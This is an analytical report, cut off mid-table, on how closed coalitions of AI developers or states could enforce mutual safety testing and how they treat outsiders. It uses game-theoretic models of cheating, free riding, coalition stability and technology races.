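# Closed coalitions for AI safety testing: how members are held to their commitments and how outsiders are treated

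## What a closed safety coalition shares, and why members may cheat

A closed coalition for AI safety testing is a group of AI developers, or of states, that chooses its own members, reserves some benefits for them and continues to compete with everyone else. Safety testing means examining an AI model for dangerous abilities (such as helping someone build a biological weapon), unwanted behaviour such as deceiving its users, and weaknesses in its safeguards. The most important companies here are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Because they are commercial rivals, joining a coalition means giving sensitive information to competitors and relying on their promises.

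Suppose three frontier developers, A, B and C, agree that the other two will test each new model before its release, and that a model that fails will not be released until its maker fixes the problem. A fourth developer, D, does not join. The case is hypothetical but plausible. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). A week later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that a deal between those two companies to test each other's models had collapsed after reaching the contract stage.

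A, B and C are the closed coalition. D is an outsider, and would still be one if the others had refused or expelled it. Compliance means following the coalition's rules, which require B to submit its model, wait for the result and hold the model back if it fails. Monitoring is how A and C find out whether B complied, and enforcement is any penalty B faces if it didn't, such as publicity, loss of access to the others' models, a fine or expulsion. B defects if it breaks the rules while A and C keep them.

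Members can cooperate on safety while still competing for customers and for the technical lead. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) count a company as cooperating if it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, and as defecting if its investment falls below that level. They acknowledge that this distinction is too sharp, because investment comes in degrees, a company can underinvest without noticing, and its partners may be unable to tell whether it is keeping the agreement. In the example, A's testers and B's engineers might disagree about whether B's model has failed, and then it isn't clear that releasing it would be defection.

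### What members can share

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether people can be excluded from using them. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this classification to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A private good, such as an oil reserve, is used up, and its owner can exclude people. A club good is not used up, but people can still be excluded from it; the paper's examples are satellite networks and academic journals. A public good, such as a stable climate, is not used up, and nobody can be excluded from it.

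AI safety falls into more than one cell of the grid. A low risk of AI disasters is a public good, because D and D's customers enjoy it whether or not D has contributed to it. But members can often keep the tools that produce the low risk to themselves. Blomquist and colleagues point out that states may want to do so for a technological lead, even where sharing would make AI safer for everyone. A closed coalition depends on this difference between the tools and the low risk they produce.

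What A, B and C might share, and what each of them risks by it, looks roughly like this:

| What members share | Kind of good | What a member risks |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Public if published, club if members keep them | Techniques that draw out a model's full ability can improve a rival's model or help a criminal |
| Test results | Club, though general lessons can become public | Results show what an unreleased model can do, and sometimes how careless its maker was |
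| Access to models | Close to private, since each tester takes up computing power and staff time | Loss of trade secrets; tampering |
| Incident reports | Club while details stay confidential, public once the lesson circulates | Details show thieves and rivals where the weak points are |
| Threat intelligence (who is attacking or misusing models, and how) | Club, since publication can warn the attackers | Reports can give away how a member detects attacks |
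| Limits on release or training | Public, since lower risk reaches everyone | Time and sales, while outsiders carry on |

Members lose little by sharing some safety information. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that it is in developers' own interest to share some research results and information widely. Sharing can also benefit enemies. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this case and explains that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

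In AI, methods for testing safety are often also useful for improving products. Testers of language models found that the instruction to "think step by step" raised performance on many tasks. The instruction helps testers find out what a model can do at its best, but it also helps developers build better products, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some developers have since written it into their models' standing instructions. A member who shares a good way of eliciting dangerous abilities may therefore be showing other members how to elicit abilities in general.

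Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, ranks such items by risk. She considers what the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, should share with sister institutes abroad. Testing standards and definitions of an "incident" are easy cases. Detailed test methods, and results for models already on the market, are less clear-cut. She treats pre-release results, access to unreleased models and reports of cyber incidents at frontier developers as sensitive, and would share them only with a few trusted allies, if at all. Bucknall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using different criteria. They ask whether a joint project would advance AI capabilities generally, help the rival in particular, expose secrets or create an opportunity for harm, and they judge shared protocols and verification research easier than shared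 infrastructure and joint evaluations.

Both rankings concern states, but the order presumably holds for companies, which also depend on their secrets for income. This is a problem for A, B and C, because their agreement starts with sensitive information. A would learn the most about B's new model from the information B has the most reason to withhold.

Incident reports and threat intelligence should be easier to share, since the members face the same attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes this argument, and adds that general cybersecurity channels lack a consistent way to collect AI-specific incidents, remove the sensitive details and share the rest among competing developers. In practice, developers seem to share much less than this argument would suggest. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a survey of how developers handle reports of flaws in their models, found little evidence that developers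 share these reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

### Cheating inside and free riding outside

Once the coalition exists, B can cheat by skipping a test, running the test and hiding the result, or releasing its model before A and C have answered. Cheating gains B time, but only because A and C are still waiting for their own results. B need not be greedy to cheat. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes a hypothetical company with a very capable image-recognition model that its engineers have not properly tested under real conditions. The company knows this and deploys the model anyway, because it fears that a competitor will get to the market first.

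*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may be reluctant to share stress test results that point to inadequate safeguards or weak internal practice. If so, members will be more tempted to hide a finding the more serious it is, and monitoring that relies on their own reports will tend to miss the serious problems it is meant to catch.

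D, which has promised nothing, is tempted instead to free ride, meaning to enjoy a benefit that others pay for. It spends no money on cross-testing and loses no weeks to delay, yet it gains if A, B and C prevent an accident that would have turned the public against AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the same incentive across the whole industry. One developer's carelessness could devastate all of them, and since most of the harm would fall on its competitors, each has a strong reason to cut corners. States face both temptations and can combine them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the possibility that countries sign a safety agreement and then continue in secret, through classified programmes or private companies.

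Cheating and free riding need different remedies. A coalition can deter cheating through monitoring and enforcement, neither of which applies to D. To discourage free riding, it has to make membership worth having, which in practice means withholding club goods from non-members. Expelling a cheating member also works by withholding these goods, so it hurts B only if the coalition's test methods, model access and threat intelligence are worth more to B than the freedom to release when it likes.

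However, a developer without good test methods or warnings about attacks is probably more dangerous. How much that matters depends on what sort of problem AI safety is. Blomquist and colleagues borrow a distinction from the study of public goods between "weakest link" goods, such as disease control, which fails for everyone if it fails in one place, and "best shot" goods, where a single breakthrough can serve everybody. If AI safety is mostly a weakest-link good, shutting D out punishes free riding by weakening the developer on whom everyone's safety depends. If the main difficulty is a technical discovery that somebody has to make once, a small club of strong developers looks much better, provided it shares the discovery with everyone afterwards.

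### What competition with outsiders does to members

Competition from D can hold the coalition together. A, B and C have tools that D lacks, and the harder D competes with them, the more valuable those tools become and the more a member would lose if expelled. If customers or governments come to prefer cross-tested models, the members also share a reputation that any one of them could ruin. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, similarly expects collaboration in general to give each developer a stake in the others' commitment to safety.

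But D does not wait for test results, so it can sell its model while B's is still being tested. Askell and colleagues argue that cooperation is harder when competitors are close, because a small lead is then worth more and nobody wants to be the one who held back. B can therefore have a reason to release early even if it completely trusts the other members, A and C.

An outside rule can reduce a company's exposure, meaning what it loses by following a standard when another company does not. OpenAI gives the example of the European Union's restriction on lead in electronics. Every manufacturer that wanted to sell there had to switch to lead-free solder, so a company that complied lost little to one that did not, because the other was shut out of the market. Similarly, B would lose much less by delaying if D also had to pass a test before selling. A, B and C cannot impose that requirement,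 but a government could.

### Who can punish whom

In a coalition of companies, A and C can publicise B's breach, cut off its access, expel it, or sue if the contract allows. They can do little to D beyond keeping it out. A and C may also be punished themselves. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a 2026 analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat an agreement among frontier developers to slow down as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact of this kind.

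A coalition of states has power over companies that companies lack over one another, because a government can fine a developer on its own territory or forbid a release. But no court or police force can make the states keep their commitments to one another, so a wronged member can only retaliate or leave. The states also have to monitor one another in a way that satisfies rivals who fear spying. This has sometimes been possible. Bucknall and colleagues describe how countries in the Open Skies Treaty let one another fly unarmed aircraft over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so that the observer saw little beyond what the parties had agreed to show.

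In mixed coalitions, the government and the companies can each threaten the other. The government can regulate the companies, but its testers need information from them. Thurnherr points out that a company that distrusts a safety institute may stop sharing information if no law compels it to, and that the institute may not know what to ask for. Private evaluators are in an even weaker position. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Developers worry that evaluators working inside one company could carry its secrets to another. That fear is reasonable, but evaluators can't monitor a company well if they need its permission to report. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish.

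### Compliance and safety

Even if monitoring works and every member keeps every rule, a coalition may not make anyone safer, because its rules may require very little. A company that promises only to "aim to share" information, for example, can keep that promise without sharing any. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's promise to share information with governments and industry peers a score of 50 per cent because words such as "may" and "aim to" make it vague.

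A precise rule can also miss the danger. In another of OpenAI's hypothetical cases, a company puts semi-autonomous software on drones. The software's failure rate satisfies the regulator, but the feature meant to explain its decisions is misleading. The company knows this, but nobody with authority notices until there is a catastrophe.

A coalition's rules may also fail to cover the behaviour that matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord's audits cover how much effort a company puts into safety but don't limit how fast it develops AI, so a signatory can pass every audit and still race. If the audits made safety research more productive, developers in the model would respond to the lower risk by racing faster, which would cancel 26 to 34 per cent of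 the gain. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible.

B can also defect without endangering anyone, for example by releasing a harmless model a week early. So the number of breaches is a poor measure of danger, and a clean record is weak evidence of safety, particularly where the members chose the tests and set the pass mark themselves. A model that B delayed or changed because A found something wrong with it would be better evidence.

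## What formal models say about keeping members in line

Most formal work on cheating starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. With C and D left aside, developers A and B from the example above each release one new model per round and either comply with the coalition's testing rules or cheat. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 3. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round B should cheat, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if A complies, and 1 instead of 0 if A cheats. A reasons the same way, so both cheat and get 1 each.

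### Cheating when the game repeats

A and B will meet again, though. Suppose A complies until B cheats and then cheats for ever after, which game theorists call a grim strategy. B can now have 3 in every round, or 5 once and 1 in every later round. Which is better depends on how much B cares about the future. Let d be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round, so that d = 0.9 describes a patient developer and d = 0.2 one that cares about little except the current release. Write T for the payoff from cheating alone (5), R for mutual compliance (3) and P for mutual cheating (1). Permanent compliance is worth R/(1 − d) in total, and cheating is worth T + dP/(1 − d). B complies if the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

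d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

That is not a demanding condition for a company that hopes to be in business for years. But meeting it only shows that compliance is possible. Two developers who expect each other to cheat will go on cheating at any value of d. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) makes the same point about climate negotiations, where repetition allows better outcomes but the bad outcome remains an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone).

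The condition also assumes that A detects cheating immediately. If A takes k rounds to detect it, B collects 5 in each of those rounds before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 0.5. With k = 3, d has to be at least 0.79. If the developers release a new model every four months, three rounds take a year. A skipped test could easily stay hidden that long, particularly if A has to rely on B's own reports.

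With the outsider D back in the model, there is a chance q in each round that D ends the game and leaves A and B with nothing, for example by getting so far ahead that nobody buys their models. B gets the next round's payoff only if the game is still going, so B discounts the future by d(1 − q) instead of d.

| Rounds before A discovers cheating (k) | Lowest d that supports compliance, without D | Highest q that compliance survives, if d = 0.9 |
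|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.91 | none |

The more slowly a coalition detects cheating, the less outside threat it can withstand. If it catches cheats at once, members keep complying as long as the outsider, D, has no more than a 44 per cent chance of finishing the race in any given round. With a lag of three rounds, that limit falls to 12 per cent, and with a lag of seven, compliance fails even if D doesn't exist.

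Competition from D also increases B's loss in each round after expulsion, but the chance that D ends the game reduces the number of rounds in which B can suffer that loss. A strong outside competitor probably helps hold the members together unless it might win outright.

If anything, the table is too optimistic, because it assumes that q, D's chance of winning, is the same whether or not the members comply. If testing slows A and B down, D is more likely to win while they comply. Suppose q drops to 0.1 as soon as either member cheats, because both race from then on. If cheating is detected after one round, members keep complying only if q under compliance is below about 0.25, compared with 0.44 in the table.

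### When the evidence is noisy

In practice, A may never observe B's cheating, only something that cheating makes more likely. Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled this case in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), where firms in a cartel have agreed to limit their output. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' sales, and a low price can result from either a firm overselling or weak demand. So the firms settle on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume the cartel.

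If the firms choose the trigger price well, none of them cheats. Price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough, and every firm knows during a price war that the others have probably done nothing wrong. They have to fight anyway, because overselling would become profitable if low prices went unpunished.

For a testing coalition, the equivalent of a low price might be a serious incident after a release. B may have skipped a test, or B may have run every known test and the model failed in a new way. Suppose, with the earlier payoffs and d = 0.9, that an incident follows 10 per cent of honest rounds and 60 per cent of rounds in which somebody cheated, and that members stop cooperating for a fixed number of rounds after each incident. Three rounds are too few to deter cheating, and four are enough. Even if every member complies, the coalition then averages ten rounds of cooperation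 followed by four of punishment, so it spends more than a quarter of its time punishing members who did nothing wrong.

If incidents follow 25 per cent of honest rounds instead, even a permanent punishment is not enough to keep members in line. Only better evidence would help at that point, not harsher penalties. It also follows that a coalition with poor evidence and no record of punishing anyone is probably not enforcing its rules.

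### Who joins and who stays out

The calculations so far assume a fixed membership. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines agreements in which countries also decide whether to sign. No third party can enforce such an agreement, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it. For membership, this means that the coalition must be internally stable (no member would gain by leaving) and externally stable (no outsider would gain by joining).

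An example with ten equal parties shows how these conditions work. A party that contributes to safety loses 1, and every party, including the contributor, gains 0.4. No party contributes alone, because it would lose 1 to gain 0.4. But a coalition that acts for its members' joint benefit will contribute once it has three members, because each contribution then brings the group 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is more than the 1 lost.

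In a coalition of three, each member contributes 1 and gets 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 in benefits, a net gain of 0.2. If one leaves, the other two stop contributing, because each would get only 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 in return for 1. Everyone would then be back at zero, so no member leaves. Each of the seven outsiders gets 1.2 and contributes nothing. If one of them joined, it would get 4 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.6, half of what it already has, so no outsider joins.

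Only a coalition of three is stable. All ten would be better off if all ten contributed, since each would get 3, for a total of 30, compared with a total of 9 under the coalition of three. But any member of the full coalition could get 3.6 instead of 3 by leaving while the other nine kept contributing. Barrett reached the same general result with two different models, finding that when many countries share a resource, such agreements can do little to improve on what the countries would have done separately.

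Repetition may not be enough to hold the larger coalition together. If one party leaves, the other nine could threaten to stop contributing for good, which would leave the deserter with nothing. However, each of the nine would lose 2.6 by carrying out the threat, so once the deserter has gone they would do better to drop it. Barrett's second model, a repeated game, rules out such threats by requiring that the players would not want to renegotiate a punishment when the time came to carry it out. Nordhaus likewise observes that in large groups such punishments also hurt the punishers, so dissolving the agreement after any violation can support cooperation only among a few countries. A, B and C may be few enough, but a coalition of all frontier developers and their governments might be too large, unless some leading member is willing to accept the losses from punishing.

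### Withholding benefits from outsiders

The coalition can also make leaving less attractive by keeping some of the benefit for members. If outsiders receive only five sixths of it, for example, each contribution gives them 0.33 instead of 0.4.

| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets, if nothing is withheld | A member that leaves gets, if one sixth is withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
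| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

All ten can now stay together, but only just, because each member gets 3 whether it stays or leaves. Withholding slightly more than a sixth would make staying the better choice. In coalitions of four to nine, a member still gains by leaving. The coalition of three is as stable as before.

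So a coalition of three cannot grow to ten by adding one member at a time, because the fourth would leave, and so would the fifth. This is why treaties often have a minimum-participation rule, under which nobody has any obligations until a certain number of parties have signed. With a minimum of ten, a party can sign early without risking being one of four contributors while six others contribute nothing. The rule only gets the coalition started, and after that the withheld sixth has to keep members from leaving.

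The share of the benefits that the coalition has to withhold from outsiders also falls as it grows. It must withhold half to hold four members together, a quarter for seven, and a sixth for ten. The share can fall because a larger coalition produces more benefits, so losing a small share of them can matter more to an outsider than losing a large share of a small coalition's benefits. A small club of developers therefore needs to withhold a large share to grow without a minimum-participation rule, and small clubs have the most outsiders to exclude.

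That exclusion can reduce the total benefit. If all ten parties join, nobody loses the withheld sixth because there are no outsiders. If the coalition stays at three, the seven outsiders lose 0.2 each, and the total benefit falls from 9 to 7.6 without changing any party's decision. For a safety coalition, part of that loss would be a more dangerous model from D.

The problem is worse if D's accidents also harm the members. Withholding a warning from D then exposes A, B and C to an accident that the warning might have prevented. They will be tempted to relent and share it, and D, knowing this, has less reason to join. Safety information therefore seems a poor choice of club good. The model doesn't specify what the withheld benefit is, so a coalition could publish its test methods and warnings and reserve for members something that D can lack without becoming more dangerous, such as a seal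 of approval that customers trust.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus distinguishes between internal penalties, which players impose with moves from the game itself, as when A stops complying because B has stopped, and external penalties, which come from some other relationship between the players. His climate club uses an external penalty, imposed through trade. Members agree on a minimum domestic price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, including goods that have nothing to do with carbon.

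He tested the idea in a model of the world economy with 15 regions, each of which joins if joining raises its own income. He ran 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, with eleven tariff rates, from 0 to 10 per cent. For each version, a computer searched for a stable coalition, meaning one in which no group of regions could do better by joining or leaving together. This test is stricter than internal and external stability.

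Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. Nordhaus also ran the model without a tariff, starting with a coalition of the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and the coalition fell apart in every run. At the two lower carbon prices, a tariff of 2 per cent or more was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a tariff of 5 per cent achieved over 90 per cent of the possible gains. Tariffs worked by making it more profitable to join than to stay out. For example, with a carbon price of $25 and the other high-income countries already in the club, joining would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year if there were no tariff. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion a year by joining, partly because it would escape the tariff and partly because it could charge the tariff to others.

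Unlike most penalties, a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it in the model, so members have no reason to relent. A coalition that withholds safety results from D gains nothing directly and may put itself in danger.

With a target carbon price of $100, the club mostly failed, and even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region. The cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price while the penalty for staying out remains the same, so at some point countries prefer to pay the tariff. At medium tariff rates, the actual global average carbon price was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 target. If safety testing works the same way, a coalition that demands six months of testing before each release could produce less testing overall than one that demands six weeks, unless it can also impose a much larger penalty.

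Nordhaus's model makes several generous assumptions. It assumes that outsiders do not retaliate with tariffs, and he proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation. It also excludes payments between members because these can break a coalition apart. If three members split a gain of 300 equally, for example, two of them can propose taking 110 each and leaving the third with 80. Members of an AI coalition would have the same problem if they bargained over how much access each gets to the others' models. Nordhaus presents the club as an extended example, not a treaty proposal, and warns about the damage it could do to the trading system.

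He also mentions a case he did not model that may be closer to AI, in which harm is unlimited once total emissions pass some threshold. Many different combinations of countries could then keep emissions below the threshold, and a coalition might survive the departure of any one country but not several countries joining and leaving at once.

### What rivals know about each other

Unlike the models above, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is about a race that one party can win. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

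A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the game for three states of knowledge. With n teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, each picks a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. So safety falls as enmity rises and as the number of teams grows. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, because a leader with a rival close behind can't afford much caution. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

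| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Members of a testing coalition learn how capable their rivals' unreleased models are, which could make a race more dangerous or safer. In every row of the table, more knowledge means at least as much danger. But when enmity and μ are both low, a race in which every team knows all the teams' capabilities can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own.

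The table also suggests that the number of teams racing and their enmity, meaning how much they mind losing to one another, can matter more than what they know. A coalition that turned five hostile teams into two, or halved the enmity between two teams, would reduce the risk by more than the extra knowledge raised it. But an agreement to test each other's models would leave A, B and C racing as three separate teams, with better information about one another.

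Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption for a race between two states. They add a parameter, m, that sets how decisive a lead is. If one state is ahead by 0.1 after subtracting its safety effort, it wins about 52 per cent of the time when m = 1, about 65 per cent when m = 6 and more than 99 per cent when m = 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the case in which m is infinite.

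Whether open information is more dangerous than secrecy depends on how much luck affects the race. Two states that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and both cut corners. The first effect is stronger when luck plays a large part, but the second is stronger when small leads decide the race, which makes open information more dangerous than secrecy. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch comes at about m = 6.

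Two cases from the Cold War illustrate the model. American officials overestimated the Soviet missile programme in the late 1950s and rushed to catch up, although the Soviet Union was not ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, by contrast, the Soviet Union openly launched its Sputnik satellite in October 1957, and the Americans, who were close behind, sped up a programme they had treated as a low priority. Both cases fit the model, but the researchers picked them as illustrations, and a different selection might have fitted less well.

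Whether cross-testing eases or intensifies a race depends on how much a small lead in AI is worth, which nobody can measure well at present. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states tend to see a race as decisive when they expect rapid progress and are confident they know how to achieve it. If that is right, sharing results would be safest early in a technology's development and most dangerous near the end, when the coalition presumably needs it most.

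They also consider races in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each state's caution then partly benefits its rival, so both states take less care, and the danger rises with the loser's share of the risk. An outsider like D would have this effect on the members if it kept testing risky models after falling behind.

### Deals between a leader and a laggard

*The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, describes an arrangement in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries with the laggard, and in exchange the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous kind of technology. This is almost the opposite of a club, which withholds things from outsiders to make them join. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear power under a treaty in which they give up nuclear weapons.

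A laggard won't accept a leader's promise of payment, because it expects the leader to stop paying once it is far enough ahead. Sharing technology instead keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its word, which gives the leader a reason to keep it. This bargain can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. When the prize for coming first is large, it works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is very close presumably prefers its chances in the race, and one that is very far behind has nothing to threaten the leader with.

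*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, is more reassuring about weak laggards. If the laggard is not very capable, or the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Leaving out a weak developer may therefore be less risky for a coalition than leaving out a strong and hostile one.

### Recent models of AI agreements

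*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sketches a simple model in which two blocs have agreed to limit their AI development and either can restart the race. A bloc's decision to defect depends on how much defecting first would raise its chance of winning and how much the agreement reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose winning is worth 10 more to a bloc than losing, and a catastrophe would lower its payoff by 100. If defecting first raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, the gain is worth about 2. An agreement that lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points would then be worth keeping.

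If two agreements reduce risk equally, the one that gives the first defector a smaller head start should be more stable. A rule that makes developers delay releasing a finished model therefore looks fragile, because a defector can release it the next day. A limit on large training runs looks more stable, because a defector would have to start the run before it gained anything.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models when a developer stops waiting and launches. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any intellectual task as well as people.) The leader bears a cost I. If the project succeeds, the leader receives most of its value V and the follower receives a share S. If it fails, both suffer the same loss. Leading becomes as good as following when V reaches I/((1 − 2S)π), where π is the probability of success.

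The loss from a disaster does not appear in that formula because the developer suffers it whoever launches, so it is no reason to let the other go first. With a cost of 1, a disaster loss of 10, a success probability of 0.8 and a follower's share of 10 per cent, a developer launches once the project is worth about 1.6, although launching has a negative expected payoff until it is worth about 4.2. Between those values, the developer expects to lose by launching, but it would lose at least as much by letting its rival go first. If the follower's share rises to 40 per cent, both thresholds become 6.25 and the developer no longer launches at an expected loss.

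Sharing the proceeds of success might therefore remove the reason to hurry, which sharing test results cannot do. The paper's case for enforcement also relies on there being few AI developers, which makes it easier for them to identify possible partners and see violations, but it acknowledges that each deal still takes resources to set up and verify.

### Equal players, visible cheating and known payoffs

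The threshold of 0.5 in the first example applies to two identical developers. If A is ahead and would get 8 from cheating alone, because it is the one that might win, its threshold rises to (8 − 3)/(8 − 1), or about 0.71, while B's stays at 0.5. If both have d = 0.6, B would comply but A would not, and B's willingness alone cannot sustain the agreement. At d = 0.9, a developer will comply unless cheating alone pays more than 21, but that limit drops to about 8.4 if detection takes three rounds. Payoffs that large are plausible when a single release might decide the whole race. If a developer wins outright by cheating, there are also no later rounds in which the others could punish it.

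Equality also affects the membership results. In a version of Nordhaus's model without a coalition, ten equal countries would set a carbon price at 10 per cent of the efficient level, because each counts only the tenth of the damage it suffers itself. Fewer, larger players do better because each suffers more of the harm it causes. By the same logic, three equal developers without an agreement would take about a third of the right amount of care if all the harm from AI fell on them, but most of it would fall on other people. A coalition that maximises its members' welfare also ignores those people, and it could still meet every stability condition.

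All of these models assume that anyone who saw a member's conduct would know whether it complied. If the rule is as vague as "test thoroughly", A and B might each believe that the other cheated first, and a grim strategy would then end the coalition over a misunderstanding.

The payoffs are the most doubtful part of these models. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in which a nation gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races. They argue that these payoffs are wrong because racing also raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner, and because it is doubtful that the winner could dominate everyone else. They concede that racing may be warranted for a nation whose opponent is certain to race.

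If they are right, racing alone is worth less than 3, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. Members then need a way to show one another that they are holding back, such as inspections, and have little need for penalties such as fines. But if A believes this and B still believes in the original payoffs, A will see no need for penalties and B will cheat.

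## Theories of blocs led by one strong state

Large coalitions have trouble punishing deserters because the punishment also hurts the punishers. A single strong member might be willing to accept that harm and could then make the others keep their commitments without a world government. Scholars of international relations have studied such blocs for decades, but they disagree about why weaker members go along. Some think the weaker members get a fair exchange, some think they lack alternatives, and some think the rules demand so little that nobody minds following them. Their evidence comes from troops, tariffs, currencies and banks, so applying it to AI is inference unless a study of AI supports it.

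### The exchange between a leader and its followers

Scholars usually call the international system anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above states. *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* associates the realist version of this view with political scientists such as Hans Morgenthau. In this version, each state struggles against the others for survival, and a dominant country can bring stability only for a time. In *Regional hierarchy*, the political scientist David Lake (2009) agrees that there is no world government, but he argues that some relationships between states are not anarchic, because one state accepts the other's right to give it orders. He calls such a relationship a hierarchy.

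A strong state provides a weaker one with order, which includes protection from violence, reasonably secure property and an expectation that others will keep their promises. In return, the weaker state obeys the commands needed to provide this order, and so loses some control over its own policy. It obeys because it regards those commands as rightful, not just because the strong state is more powerful.

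Lake argues that a leader's right to punish a disobedient follower depends on the other followers recognising that right too. When the United States set out to discipline Cuba in the 1960s, the Organization of American States declared Marxism-Leninism incompatible with the inter-American system, with only Cuba voting against. It later voted for mandatory sanctions. The support of Cuba's neighbours gave the United States grounds to claim that it was enforcing the region's rules, even though Cuba's government rejected American authority.

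The leader has obligations too. If it doesn't provide the protection it promised, its followers stop treating its commands as rightful. It also has to restrain itself, because followers accept its authority over some matters and not others. For example, a state might accept the leader's right to forbid it other alliances, but not to order it into a war. Lake therefore treats hierarchy as a matter of degree. It ranges from no authority to something like an empire, depending on how many of a state's actions the leader can rightfully regulate.

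Leaders have reasons to take on more than one follower. Protecting one state often protects its neighbours, who benefit without giving anything in return unless the leader brings them in too. The first follower in a region is also the most expensive to protect, because the leader has to build bases and acquire ships and aircraft to reach the region. It can then protect the next follower at much lower cost. An AI bloc might grow for the same reason, since a laboratory that has learned to test one country's models could probably test another's more cheaply.

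### Measuring hierarchy

Lake uses four indicators to measure American hierarchy over other states between 1950 and 2000. The last column below lists what one might count in an AI bloc. These suggestions are inferences, not part of Lake's work.

| What he counts | How the score works | Highest score in 1995 | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
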